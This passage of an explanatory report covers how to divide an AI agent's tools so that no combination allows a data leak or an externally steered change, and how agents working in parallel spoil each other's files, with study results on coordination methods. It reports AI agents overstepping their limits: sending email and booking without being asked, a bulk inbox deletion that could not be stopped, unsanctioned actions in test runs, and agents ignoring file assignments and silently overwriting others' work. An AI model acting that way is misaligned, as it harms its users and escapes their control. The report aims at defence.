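The evidence on Instinct comes mainly from its users. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* records a report by the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton that Instinct sent a harmless email from her account without asking. Spear Street Technology later said that it took early users' security concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions. This statement acknowledges a problem but doesn't confirm her report. Heute mentions one user who lost $300 because Instinct cancelled a flight too early, and another who paid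 $200 for a restaurant booking after asking only for options.

In another case, the product founder Claire Vo reported that Instinct summarised her emails three hours after she had disconnected her Google account. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), a summary written by AI, describes this as continued access to inboxes. But AI Incident Database's *Instinct* page states that Instinct had kept copies of older emails and that nobody has confirmed any continued access to the account. Even if Instinct no longer had access, the case shows that disconnecting a tool does not remove what the agent has already read.

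An agent can sometimes cause harm with access to only one account. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes Meta's director of AI safety, whose installation of an agent called OpenClaw began deleting her inbox in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

We can't calculate a rate of unintended actions from these stories, because nobody has published how many errands went well. Kumari does cite one count from controlled tests. In cybersecurity challenges run by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The tests included recent models, among them Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But a hacking exercise encourages behaviour that a restaurant booking doesn't, and the tests weren't about combined tools.

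### A review of six tools

The shop owner can review each agent in four steps:

1. List its tools, including those that the host provides by default.
2. Mark whether each tool reads private data, brings in outside text, sends something out or changes something. One tool can do several of these.
3. Find the combinations that allow a leak or a steered change.
4. Narrow or remove tools where possible, then divide the rest between agents or sessions so that no dangerous combination remains together.

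Suppose her desktop client has these six tools, all with descriptions from companies she trusts. She writes the bookkeeping file herself.

| Tool | Reads private data | Brings in outside text | Sends something out | Changes something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the bookkeeping file | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read email | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fetch any web page | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send email | No | No | Yes | No |
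| Edit the price list | No | No | No | Yes |
| Issue refunds | No | No | No | Yes |

The web tool counts as a way to send data because the address it requests can contain text copied from elsewhere. This is easy to miss because the tool seems only to read.

A leak needs three abilities, but some pairs of tools here provide all three. The pairs that allow a leak are reading the bookkeeping file and fetching pages, reading email and fetching pages, and reading email and sending it. A steered change needs a source of outside text and a tool that changes something. There are two of each, which gives four more dangerous pairs. Seven of the 15 possible pairs of the six tools are therefore dangerous, and any larger dangerous set contains at least one of them.

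Reading email, fetching pages and editing the price list each form a dangerous pair with the other two, so she needs at least three sessions. Three are also enough:

- *Reading:* read email and the bookkeeping file.
- *Web:* fetch pages.
- *Acting:* read the bookkeeping file, send email, edit the price list and issue refunds.

She could manage with two sessions by limiting the web tool to the payment company's documentation. If she trusts what is published there, the tool no longer brings in strangers' text or sends data to strangers, which removes four of the seven pairs. The other three all involve reading email, so only the email-reading tool has to stay apart from the tools that send or change things.

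The division works only if the host switches off the other tools in each session, which also keeps their descriptions out of the context. The sessions must not share a memory either, or the acting session may receive text from an email that the reading session opened last week. Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* recommends wiping an agent's memory after disconnecting its accounts, and the same precaution makes sense here. The owner can also undo the division by pasting a whole email into the acting session, so she should type in only the price or amount she has decided on.

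Using three sessions takes her more time. If a supplier emails her that a price has gone up, the undivided client could check the supplier's website, correct the price list and answer the email after one request. With three sessions, she has to ask for a summary, look up the page separately, enter the new price and say what the reply should be. If that takes an extra minute for each of 20 messages, she loses 20 minutes a day.

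She also loses help that depends on access to several tools at once. In Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp*, one user describes how Instinct noticed a tax notice in his email, asked for his login details and settled the matter, which he would otherwise have paid an accountant to do. A reading session could still point out the notice, but it couldn't deal with it. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* calls an agent without a calendar or credit card "little more than a glorified chatbot". That seems too harsh for a client that can still sort and summarise her mail, but it fairly describes what the makers of these products are trying to avoid.

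For some tasks, she can keep most of the convenience by doing only the last step herself. In the first Hindustan Times article, the writer asked OpenAI's agent Dots to open the cancellation pages for several subscriptions, then pressed each final button personally. In *The Tatkal test for AI agent Instinct*, Kawale (2026) gave Instinct the login for India's railway booking site but personally entered the payment PIN. The agent did the tedious part, including 22 browser sessions to get past the site's bot filter, and could not spend money by itself. This works well for payments, where the amount and the recipient are easy to check, but less well for an email with a long attachment, which she would have to read before sending.

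## How agents working at the same time spoil each other's work

Splitting tools between sessions breaks up dangerous combinations, but agents working at the same time can still spoil each other's work, as in the earlier example of two of the shop owner's agents editing the same price list.

### Two saves from one version

At 10:00, the desktop client and the coding assistant both read version 7 of the price list. The desktop client has to add a column of delivery times, and the coding assistant has to correct two prices.

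| Time | Coding assistant | Desktop client | Price list on the disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads version 7 | Reads version 7 | Version 7: wrong prices, no new column |
| 10:03 | Saves the corrected prices | Still works from version 7 | Version 8: correct prices, no new column |
| 10:05 | Has finished | Saves the new column | Version 9: wrong prices, new column |

The client's copy was out of date from 10:03, so the decision to save at 10:05 was a stale read, meaning a decision based on a version that has since changed. Because the client had worked from the 10:00 version, the save also erased the coding assistant's change, an error called a lost update. If the client had saved first, the new column would have disappeared instead.

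Nothing on the laptop prevents this. Ordinary files don't have the version numbers shown in the table, and an ordinary save replaces whatever the file contains, so both agents can truthfully report that they did their job.

*S-Bus* (2026), which proposes a program to manage the data that agents share, says the fault occurs when two agents read the same version of a file, one saves its changes, and the other then saves changes based on the old version without rereading the file. A log of reads and saves is enough to detect this, but detecting it doesn't establish whether the resulting file still makes sense.

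A stale read can also do damage when no agent overwrites another's file. In *Position*, a paper about concurrency (work that overlaps in time), Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example with two coding agents. One agent reads a file of shared functions and starts writing a new file that calls one of them. Meanwhile, the other agent renames that function. Both files are saved intact, but the new one calls the function by its old name, so the call fails.

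Database researchers call their test for such cases serializability. Overlapping work passes if doing the jobs one at a time, in some order, could have produced the same result. *CoAgent* (2026) calls this the ideal property for a system of several agents. The price list fails the test because either order would have left both the new column and the corrected prices in the file.

### Why slow reasoning matters

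Agents, like people, can overwrite each other's changes to a file. Yang and colleagues point out that reading and writing a file take milliseconds, but a model often reasons for seconds or minutes in between. Other agents can change the file several times during that time.

Suppose, as an invented example, that other people and programs change a file at random, four times an hour on average. The chance of at least one change during a task lasting *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−4*t*), which is about 28% for a five-minute task and about 0.1% for a one-second edit.

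The calculation assumes that the agent reads the file only once, at the start, and that changes come at a steady average rate, independently of each other and of the agent's own work. On a real laptop, changes probably come in bursts. If the shop owner starts two agents on the same job, the risk is higher than 28% while both are working and close to zero for the rest of the day.

The 28% is also the chance of any change, including harmless ones. According to *CoAgent*, most overlaps between what one agent reads and another writes don't affect the first agent's plan. For example, another agent might add a line to a log that the first agent had only skimmed. If only one change in ten matters, the chance of a harmful one during a five-minute task falls to about 3%. Someone who gives her agents 20 such tasks a day would still have about a 49% chance of at least one harmful change that day.

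A faster model is less likely to overwrite another agent's changes because less time passes between reading a file and saving it. Rereading the file just before saving also helps, if the agent acts on any change it finds.

### Folders, ports and databases

Agents can interfere with each other even when they edit different files, because some commands affect a whole folder. Programmers usually track a project with a version control program such as Git, which records successive states of the files as commits. Git's "stash" command sets aside uncommitted changes and returns the files to the last commit. An agent might use it to get a clean folder before running a test. If other agents are working in the same folder, their uncommitted edits disappear from it too.

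In HelixML's *Giving Every Agent Its Own Desktop* (2026), a developer recalls running five coding agents in one checkout. One agent stashed all the others' work, and the next day another ran a command to delete the checkout's contents. This is an anecdote from someone whose company sells separate desktops for agents, and he doesn't say how much work he lost. But it is plausible, because Git doesn't record which agent made an uncommitted change and therefore cannot stash one agent's edits and leave the rest alone.

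When one agent switches to another branch, which is a separate line of development, it can change the files that a second agent is about to read. An agent that commits everything in a shared folder can also include another agent's half-finished work.

Ports are a simpler case, because normally only one program can listen on a given port at a time. Suppose the shop owner opens two sessions of her coding assistant, and each tries to start a test copy of the website on the same port. The second copy fails to start, which is easy to notice. The second agent may then stop the program that holds the port, which shuts down the first agent's test site. Or it may overlook the error and run its tests against the first agent's copy, so it tests the wrong code.

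Databases can lose updates in the same way as files. Say the shop has ten mugs in stock. The browser assistant reads that number to record a sale of two, and the coding assistant reads it to remove three broken ones. The first writes 8 and the second overwrites it with 7, although only five mugs are left.

To prevent this, databases use transactions, which group several reads and writes so that other programs cannot interfere. But a transaction protects only what happens inside it. If an agent reads the stock in one transaction, takes a minute to work out the new number and writes it in another, a different program can change the stock in between. Locking the data for the whole minute would make every other program wait, which Yang and colleagues consider a serious drawback. Here it would be safer for the agent to tell the database to subtract two than to write 8, because the database would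 then subtract from the current number.

### One browser, one mouse and one screen

Agents that work through a graphical interface share things that people rarely think of as data, such as a browser tab. The maker of the Cursor code editor confirms in a forum reply (*Browser should be agent session-specific*) that its agent sessions share one browser, so parallel sessions can interfere with each other. For example, one agent may open a page in a tab where another is still filling in a form. Cursor suggests letting only one agent use the browser at a time. Telling an agent to open a new tab helps only sometimes, because the cause lies in how the editor is built.

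Giving each agent its own tab wouldn't prevent every conflict. Tabs in the same browser profile normally share logins, so if one agent logs out of a shop's administration page, agents in other tabs lose access too.

The desktop itself is even harder to share, because a computer normally has one mouse pointer and the keyboard types into one window at a time. In *My Two AI Tasks Kept Fighting for the Same Mouse*, CodeKing describes an assistant with two valid tasks on Windows, one to log in to a website through the desktop and the other to open a different program. One task can bring its window to the front while the other is typing, and the next click lands in the wrong place. His account is another anecdote, from a developer promoting his own tool for managing agents. The shop owner could cause the same collision by using the mouse while an agent is working.

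Stale reads also affect clicks. An agent that controls a screen typically takes a screenshot, sends it to the model, waits for an answer and then clicks. If a window opens or a page moves in the meantime, the click can hit something that wasn't in the screenshot. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in browser agents, which choose an action from an earlier view of the page and apply it to the current page.

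*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured the gap between when an agent captured a screenshot and when it sent the resulting click or keystroke to the operating system. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds across ten tasks from OSWorld, a collection of tests for agents that operate a computer. Ten tasks are too few to conclude much about other agents, and faster models would shorten the gap.

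If something relevant on the screen changes at random, on average once a minute, there is about a 10% chance that it changes in the 6.51 seconds between an agent's look at the screen and its click. For a person who clicks half a second after looking, the chance would be under 1%. The study examined this gap because an attacker could use it, but a second agent or a pop-up message can also change the screen in that time and cause the same mistake. The mistake goes uncaught because the agent doesn't look at the screen again immediately before clicking.

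### What happened when sub-agents worked in parallel

The best evidence on how often agents interfere with each other's work comes from software development. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents that can start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of a task. The models, chosen in July 2026, were GPT-5.4 for Codex, Claude Opus 5 for Claude Code and Kimi K3 for Kimi Code.

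Each agent attempted 354 tasks twice, once with sub-agents and once without, for a total of 2,124 runs across all agents. One hundred of the tasks were short repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The other 254 were larger jobs, such as translating a package into another programming language or rebuilding a program from its documentation.

To classify the failures, two annotators first drew up a list of failure patterns from 50 records. Three annotators then covered all 1,062 runs in which sub-agents were available. Two of them independently judged each run, comparing it with the same agent's attempt at the same task without sub-agents. Their agreement was fairly good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). A senior author settled the remaining disputes.

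They found 804 instances of failure patterns in 650 of the runs, and sorted them into four groups.

| Group | Instances | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared state and merging | 267 | 33.2% | A sub-agent overwrites a finished file |
| Managing sub-agents during the work | 233 | 29.0% | The main agent waits for sub-agents until time runs out |
| Dividing the work | 229 | 28.5% | The main agent starts so many investigations that it never finishes building |
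| Passing on information | 75 | 9.3% | A sub-agent receives incomplete requirements |

In the first group, 213 instances involved several agents writing to the same or related files. In one, Codex had already written and built a program when its sub-agent replaced two of the files with versions that followed a different design. Codex noticed and had to reconcile the two versions.

The other 54 instances involved a shared environment. Two of Claude Code's sub-agents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their test files. One of them then continued with the other's files without noticing. In another run, a sub-agent replaced the system-wide Git program, which changed the results of later checks. Collisions like these could happen on the shop owner's laptop even if each agent had its own project folder.

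The 33.2% is a share of failure patterns, so it doesn't mean that collisions caused a third of failed tasks. One run can contain several patterns, and a run with a collision can still succeed. The program that Codex had to reconcile, for example, passed its official test. At most 267 of the 1,062 runs (25%) contained a collision of this kind.

Parallel work also brought some gains. This table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent fully solved, first without sub-agents and then with them.

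| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (short repairs) | 100 | 71.0 → 71.0 | 83.0 → 59.0 | 77.0 → 59.0 |
| RepoZero (translating code) | 150 | 40.0 → 40.7 | 42.7 → 26.7 | 37.3 → 38.7 |
| NL2Repo (building from a description) | 26 | 34.6 → 57.7 | 57.7 → 65.4 | 57.7 → 46.2 |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding programs) | 50 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
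| LoopsBench (long series of changes) | 28 | 21.4 → 25.0 | 7.1 → 21.4 | 25.0 → 25.0 |

Over all tasks, Codex improved by 2.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Claude Code lost 11.9 points and Kimi Code about 5, and both losses were statistically significant. Li and colleagues emphasise the gains on long tasks, especially on LoopsBench, but these rest on few cases. Claude Code solved four LoopsBench tasks with sub-agents that it failed without them, and none the other way round. If each of the four had been equally likely to go either way, all four would have gone the same way one time in eight.

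Parallel work was rarely faster. With sub-agents, average running time rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark group. Among the 366 cases that an agent solved both with and without sub-agents, the run with sub-agents was at least 20% faster in only 46. These faster runs tended to involve separate pieces of work. In one, eight of Kimi Code's sub-agents prepared supporting files and checks while the main agent wrote the central part of the program, which cut the time from 734 to 468 seconds. Other gains came from trying alternative solutions or from having a sub-agent check the main agent's work.

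The results for individual agents don't show a simple link between collisions and failed tasks. Simultaneous writing made up 62.9% of Codex's failure patterns, yet Codex was the only agent that didn't get worse overall. It may have repaired many of its collisions by using more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Codex used 24.12 million tokens per solved task with sub-agents and 7.69 million without, but the study doesn't separate the tokens used for repairs from those used for other sub-agent work. Claude Code, whose results worsened the most, struggled mainly with uneven division of the work, such as starting too many sub-agents, which accounted for 39.8% of its failure patterns.

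The shop owner could see more or fewer collisions than this. Sub-agents are designed to work on one project together, so they touch the same files more often than a browser assistant and a coding assistant would. But they have a main agent that assigned the work and can notice an overwrite. Her three products have no coordinator unless she does that job herself.

### How many failures come from concurrency

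Yang and colleagues make a broader claim than Li and colleagues. They argue that many failures researchers blame on poor communication or coordination between agents are really concurrency failures, such as stale reads and lost updates. If they are right, better models or clearer messages would help less than the concurrency controls databases have used for decades.

The examples in their paper are convincing, but its statistics are weaker. The largest figure comes from an experiment in *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which missing synchronisation and conflicting states accounted for 67.1% of failures. The experiment split a dataset among 2 to 100 agents and asked them all for an answer that depended on the whole dataset.

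The 67.1% is the sum of two failure categories. Of the 301 classified runs, 153 of which were successful, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others in 37.2% and submitted different answers in 29.9%. But 67 runs belong to both categories. Counting each run once gives 135 runs, which is 45% of all the classified runs, or 91% of the 148 failures if none of the successful runs belongs to either category. Correcting the arithmetic might therefore strengthen the argument.

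Inferring causes from these categories is a bigger problem. One agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 of 100 agents, so its information was incomplete rather than out of date. Requiring every agent to wait for the rest might have helped, so "missing synchronisation" is a reasonable description of that case. But the original data didn't change during a run, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was reasoning about information the agents had gathered. In 28.6% of the runs, agents received all the data they needed but still calculated the wrong answer.

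Yang and colleagues also say their claim concerns agents that read or change shared data, and that systems with separate inputs face less risk. Silo-Bench gives every agent a separate input, so it is an odd choice for their main statistical support. The different explanations are more surprising because three people worked on both papers.

Yang and colleagues also cite a figure from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which examined seven systems on more than 200 tasks. Yang and colleagues put "inter-agent misalignment" at 36.9% of failures and attribute it to stale reads and inconsistent state. Cemri and colleagues divide this category into six kinds of failure, none of which they define as a stale read. The six add up to about 32% in one version of the paper. Some of these failures may have involved outdated information, but finding out would require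 rereading the records.

Better evidence comes from changing how agents share files and seeing whether the results change. Yang and colleagues cite one comparison of this kind, from a system called CAID. Agents with separate working folders and a check before merging succeeded in 63.3% of cases, compared with 55.5% for agents in a shared folder and 57.2% for a single agent. This suggests that sharing a folder can cancel the benefit of extra agents, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the folders from that of the check.

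The study by Li and colleagues gives a more direct estimate, because its annotators looked for collisions in the records of each run. A third of the failure patterns involved shared state. The share rises to 54% if one also counts sub-agents that started, finished or delivered their results at the wrong time, but most of the additional cases were sub-agents that ended too early, often because time ran out. Many failures in parallel coding work can therefore fairly be called concurrency failures, but only a very broad definition of concurrency would make them the majority.

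### Signs of a collision

The shop owner will usually notice a collision only through its effects. Each of these signs also has a more ordinary explanation.

| What she sees | How a collision could cause it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| An edit has vanished | Another agent saved an older copy or stashed the folder | The agent reported an edit that it never saved |
| Tests fail only when several agents are working | The agents share a port, a database or a temporary folder | The laptop is overloaded and a test runs out of time |
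| Agents keep repairing the same thing | Each repair undoes another agent's change | An agent has misunderstood the fault |
| A program reports that a port is already in use | Another agent's test site holds the port | A program from an earlier session is still running |
| A click or some text ends up in the wrong window | Two agents are using the same screen | A message appeared just before the click |

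Repeated repairs are especially misleading because each one looks like progress. The coding assistant corrects the two prices, the desktop client saves an old copy over the correction, and the assistant finds the wrong prices again. If the owner reads only the assistant's reports, she may conclude that it can't fix a simple mistake.

To tell a collision from an ordinary fault, she can repeat the work with only one agent running, then with both. One successful attempt with both is weak evidence that they don't collide, because collisions depend on timing. If a collision spoiled 28% of attempts, as in the earlier illustration, three attempts in a row would all succeed about 37% of the time, and ten in a row about 4% of the time. She should run these tests on a copy of her files, since a failed attempt may erase something. She also can't rely on error messages to count the failures, because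 the lost price corrections produced none. She might first learn of them from a customer who paid the old price.

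## Choosing a way to coordinate changes to shared files

The shop owner can protect her price list most reliably by never running two agents on it at once. If that takes too much time, she has six other options, each needing more software or more cooperation from the agents than the one before.

### One agent at a time

The owner starts the second agent only after the first has finished. The desktop client would then read version 8 of the price list and keep the corrected prices. Running the agents one at a time needs no extra software, and it prevents collisions over ports, databases and the mouse as well as files.

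An agent's context can still hold an old copy of a file. If the desktop client read the price list this morning, the model may use the old prices without opening the file again. According to *CoAgent*, systems that pass work between agents avoid this by handing over the whole updated context or by clearing it so that the next agent must reread everything. The owner can get the same effect by opening a new session for each task. She also has to leave the files alone while an agent works on them.

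How much time agents lose by waiting for each other depends on how separate their tasks are. In *S-Bus*, four agents that each wrote to their own item took 5.29 seconds together and 22.05 seconds in turn, which is close to the best case for parallel work. Overlapping tasks gain less from running in parallel. In *CoAgent*, two uncoordinated agents worked about 1.5 times as fast together as in turn, but they got the wrong result in most runs. Li and colleagues found that parallel sub-agents rarely saved time on programming work, so waiting is often the least wasteful option.

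### Assigned files

The owner can instead give each agent a set of files that it alone may change. Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, calculate what happens without such a division. If *N* agents each pick one of *K* files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is

1 − (1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

If each agent picks one of five files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is 20% with two agents and 52% with three. Assigning each agent a different file beforehand reduces the chance to zero, provided the agents comply.

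Agents often edit files assigned to other agents if the assignment is only an instruction. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this on Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python projects that keep their tests but lack the code to pass them. Four agents shared a folder and were told to keep to their own files. On average, they passed 65.4% of a project's tests, while a single agent passed 66.4%. According to the paper, the agents frequently broke the rule and silently overwrote each other's work.

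Careful planning helps, but it doesn't fully separate the agents' work. In the same study, a manager agent divided the work so finely that 91.4% of the tasks covered a single file. Even so, half the tasks showed signs of depending on another task, and 21.7% of first-round tasks overlapped with another task's files.

Even when every agent follows the rules, one can still act on information that has since changed, which is called a stale read. In an example from *CoAgent*, one agent had to repair several online services running a faulty version of a program. Another had to set up a trial copy of one of these services, using the version that service was running. The second agent read the faulty version before the repair, and the first listed the services before the trial copy existed. Neither touched anything that belonged to the other, and both reported success, but the trial copy ended up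 with the faulty version. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have prevented this.

If the coding assistant on the laptop owns the price list and the desktop client owns a newsletter that quotes it, the newsletter could still go out with old prices. It is safer to give one agent all the files that have to agree with each other.

### Separate working copies merged later

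With Git, the owner can give each agent its own worktree, an extra folder with a separate branch of the same project. A command that clears one agent's folder then leaves the other agents' unfinished files alone. When the agents have finished, the owner merges the branches one at a time and runs the tests after each merge.

Git compares text. If two agents changed the same lines, it reports a conflict and someone has to choose. If they changed different lines, it combines them without complaint, even when the pieces no longer fit together. Suppose the shop's website calculates shipping like this:

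```python
# shipping.py
def shipping(weight_kg):
    return 4 + 2 * weight_kg
```

In one working copy, an agent changes the function to use grams and corrects every place that calls it:

```python
# shipping.py
def shipping(weight_g):
    return 4 + 0.002 * weight_g
```

In the other copy, a second agent adds a new file that still works in kilograms:

```python
# checkout.py
def order_total(price, weight_kg):
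    return price + shipping(weight_kg)
```

The changes are in different files, so Git merges them cleanly. Shipping a 3 kg parcel should cost 10, but the merged program charges 4.006. Each copy was correct by itself, and the merged program produces no error message. Only a test that checks the amount would reveal the fault, and neither agent had a reason to write one that covers both files.

The evidence on separate copies is mixed. On Commit0-Lite, Liu and colleagues found that four agents in worktrees did worse than one agent with all three models tested, by 2.6, 17.9 and 21.2 percentage points. On one project, pyjwt, a single agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed every test, while the four agents passed 5.8% of them. But in the earlier CAID comparison, agents working in separate folders, with a check before merging, did better than a single agent. The tasks and merging procedures differed,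 so these results don't settle whether separate copies help in general.

The PaperBench benchmark tests how well agents write the code for published machine-learning papers. Over 20 papers, two Sonnet agents in worktrees scored 72.7 out of 100 and a single agent scored 68.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that worktrees do best where the parts of a job correspond neatly to separate files. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, though, the agents in worktrees scored 55.8 and the single agent scored 62.9.

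Agents working in separate folders still share ports, databases and system-wide programs, and separating those would take separate accounts or virtual machines. Git also cannot merge two edited versions of an ordinary spreadsheet file line by line, so this method suits the website better than the invoices.

### Locks

A lock reserves a file for one agent. The agent takes the lock before reading the file and keeps it until after saving, and any other agent that needs the file has to wait. With a lock, the desktop client would have waited from 10:00 to 10:03 and then read version 8. To prevent stale reads too, agents also have to lock files they rely on but don't change.

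Locks suit short database transactions, but an agent has to hold them for as long as its model reasons. Coding agents also tend to read large parts of a project at the start, which means locking many files. Two agents can also deadlock, with each waiting permanently for the other to release a lock. This happens if both take a shared lock to read the price list and each then needs an exclusive lock to save it. A program then has to detect the deadlock, cancel one agent's work and undo its changes. In *CoAgent*'s tests, locks produced an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run, and two agents working at the same time finished only 1.04 times as fast as when they worked in turn.

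AgentRoom, the program that Cho and Lee built, uses a lighter kind of lock called a claim. An agent requests a file through a tool, and the program grants the claim unless another agent has the file. A refused agent is supposed to pick different work instead of waiting. Nothing stops it from editing the file anyway, although the edit will appear in the log.

An agent's claim to a file also has to take effect instantly or be confirmed before work starts. If two agents both see that a file is free and write their names beside it, each may start work. In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), each agent writes its name, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again to check whose name remains. But updates in that system took a median of 50 milliseconds and 200 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, so a slow update could let two agents proceed with the same task. A longer wait would make this less likely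 and would add very little delay compared with the time a model takes to answer.

### Version checks before saving

A version check lets agents read and work freely but refuses a save based on an outdated version. *S-Bus* puts the condition for a lost update into symbols and calls it a structural race condition. Let *s* be a shared item, *v* its version number, and δ₁ and δ₂ the changes that agents *a*₁ and *a*₂ want to make. A race occurs if

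*read*(*a*₁, *s*) = *read*(*a*₂, *s*) = *v*,

and then *save*(*a*₁, *s*, δ₁, *v*) and *save*(*a*₂, *s*, δ₂, *v*) both succeed, with no new read of *s* by *a*₂ between the two saves.

In the price list example, *v* is 7 and both agents save changes based on it. To prevent this, a program in front of the files gives each file a version number and requires every save to state the version it was based on. This is how the price list fares with such a program in place:

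| Time | Request | Current version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Both agents read the price list | 7 | Both receive version 7 |
| 10:03 | Coding assistant saves corrected prices, based on version 7 | 7 | Accepted; becomes version 8 |
| 10:05 | Desktop client saves the new column, based on version 7 | 8 | Refused |
| 10:06 | Desktop client reads the list again | 8 | Receives version 8 |
| 10:07 | Desktop client saves the new column, based on version 8 | 8 | Accepted; becomes version 9 |

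Version 9 now has both the correct prices and the new column. The program blocks other saves during each comparison, but only for a moment, because no model is reasoning at that point.

The check can cover everything an agent has read. STORM, the program by Liu and colleagues, accepts a save only if

*v*_seen(*g*) = *v*_now(*g*) for every file *g* that the agent has read.

In the shipping example, suppose the second agent read `shipping.py` and the first then switched it to grams. STORM would refuse to let the second agent save `checkout.py`, although nobody else had touched that file. When STORM refuses a save, it sends the agent the current text of the target file and a list of the other files that have changed. If the target file itself has changed, STORM also sends the differences. It then briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's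 work.

If the second agent saves `checkout.py` first, the first agent's change to grams can still pass the version check, because that agent has never read the new file. The check covers only files an agent has read, so it misses any that the agent should have looked for but didn't.

#### Results for STORM

Liu and colleagues compared STORM with a single agent and with worktrees on Commit0-Lite. In each cell below, the first number is the average project's pass rate and the second is the share of all tests passed, which depends mostly on a few large projects.

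| Model | One agent | Four agents in worktrees | Four agents with STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 / 20.7 | 63.8 / 24.6 | 82.5 / 46.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 / 34.0 | 57.4 / 16.7 | 70.5 / 61.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 / 26.8 | 44.0 / 18.5 | 63.2 / 32.3 |

STORM did better than worktrees throughout. It also passed more tests in total than a single agent with every model, but with Qwen and DeepSeek it did slightly worse per project on average. Dividing the work among agents made the results much worse on some projects. On chardet, which detects how a text file is encoded, a single Sonnet agent passed 99.7% of the tests, while four using STORM passed 22.1%.

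The single agent also had a much smaller budget of 100 steps, while each of the four agents could take 80 per task. With Sonnet, all 16 projects cost about $66 in total for the single agent, $212 for worktrees and $292 for STORM. More computing could account for part of STORM's lead over one agent, though less easily for its lead over worktrees.

Much of that second lead seems to come from comments that STORM tells agents to write, rather than from version checks. Above each piece of code they change, agents put a short comment with their name and the purpose of the change. Without these comments, STORM's scores with Sonnet fell to 70.9 and 26.6. Its lead over worktrees shrank from 18.7 points to 7.1 in an average project, and from 21.6 to 2.0 for all tests together. The owner could copy this part without installing anything, by telling her agents to leave such comments in shared files.

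#### Results for S-Bus

*S-Bus* uses each agent's web requests to work out what it has read, so agents don't have to declare this. In one test, four agents each designed a part of a data-processing system and consulted the other parts. Without the check for outdated reads, 590 of 639 saves relied on at least one outdated part, compared with none of 638 with the check.

It is less clear that this made the designs better, because the test only counted versions. In a separate experiment with 600 trials, each agent also had its own item to write, and every result was coherent whether the agents had current or outdated information.

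A more worrying result comes from 180 trials in which all the agents wrote to one shared text. Every final text contradicted itself when the check was on, compared with 85.6% when it was off and later saves erased earlier ones. A language model judged the texts, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. The check had preserved every agent's contribution, including those that disagreed, which plausibly explains the higher rate. If one agent writes that returns are free and another writes that they cost five euros, rereading before saving doesn't guarantee that either will remove the other's sentence.

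Refused saves also take time to repeat. When four agents competed for one item, 65% of attempts to save failed, and with 16 agents 85.6% failed. If each attempt fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of success within *k* attempts is 1 − *p*^*k*. Five attempts are then enough about 88% of the time with four agents, but only 54% of the time with 16. (*S-Bus* gives 47% for the second figure, which doesn't match its own formula.)

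Both programs protect only what passes through them. STORM controls the agents' editing tool, but the shop owner's coding assistant also uses a shell constantly, and shell commands can change a file without a check. STORM can detect those changes only afterwards. STORM also refuses a save when two agents have edited unrelated parts of the same file, which would be a nuisance with a long price list.

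### Live merging

Live merging sends each small edit to the other agents immediately and combines the edits automatically. The usual technique is a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT. In a text CRDT, every character has a permanent identifier, and an edit is an instruction such as "insert this after character 41". Copies that have received the same edits end up identical, whatever order the edits arrived in.

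The price corrections and the new column would both survive, with no waiting and no refused saves. But the agents have to send small edits, because if the desktop client replaces the whole file with its old copy, the old prices come back.

Identical copies can still be wrong. If one agent changes a price from 10 to 12 while another changes it to 13, each deletes the 0 and inserts a new digit, so the merged price may be 123. The shipping example would fail as it did with Git, because the two changes are in different files and the merge would keep both.

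Pugachev tested live merging on six small web programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 built each one 50 times with agents working in turn and 50 times with up to five working in parallel. The copies always converged, but working in parallel took 13.1% longer on average. The results ranged from 21.1% faster for a tic-tac-toe game to 39.4% slower for a program that displays algorithms.

The slower programs were also much longer. The parallel agents wrote nearly three times as much code for the algorithm display, and Pugachev points out that they were faster per character on five of the six tasks. But speed per character matters little to someone who is waiting for the program and doesn't need the extra code. Sonnet itself graded the results, and no person checked its grades. It rated the parallel versions 25% higher for running efficiently and 7.7% lower for code quality.

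Pugachev estimates that 5% to 10% of runs contained conflicts in meaning, such as two declarations of the same thing, but in the same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These figures can't all describe the same measure, because an overall rate can't be lower than the rate for every type of task. They come from an inspection of 60 runs, and the safest conclusion is that such conflicts occurred.

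AgentRoom adds claims and messages to live merging, which makes it possible to see what each part contributes. Cho and Lee had Claude Sonnet 4.6 build a financial ledger in six ways, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Runs | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents hand the work along in fixed stages | 6 | 0.333 |
| Two agents in separate folders, later file wins | 12 | 0.456 |
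| One agent | 32 | 0.544 |
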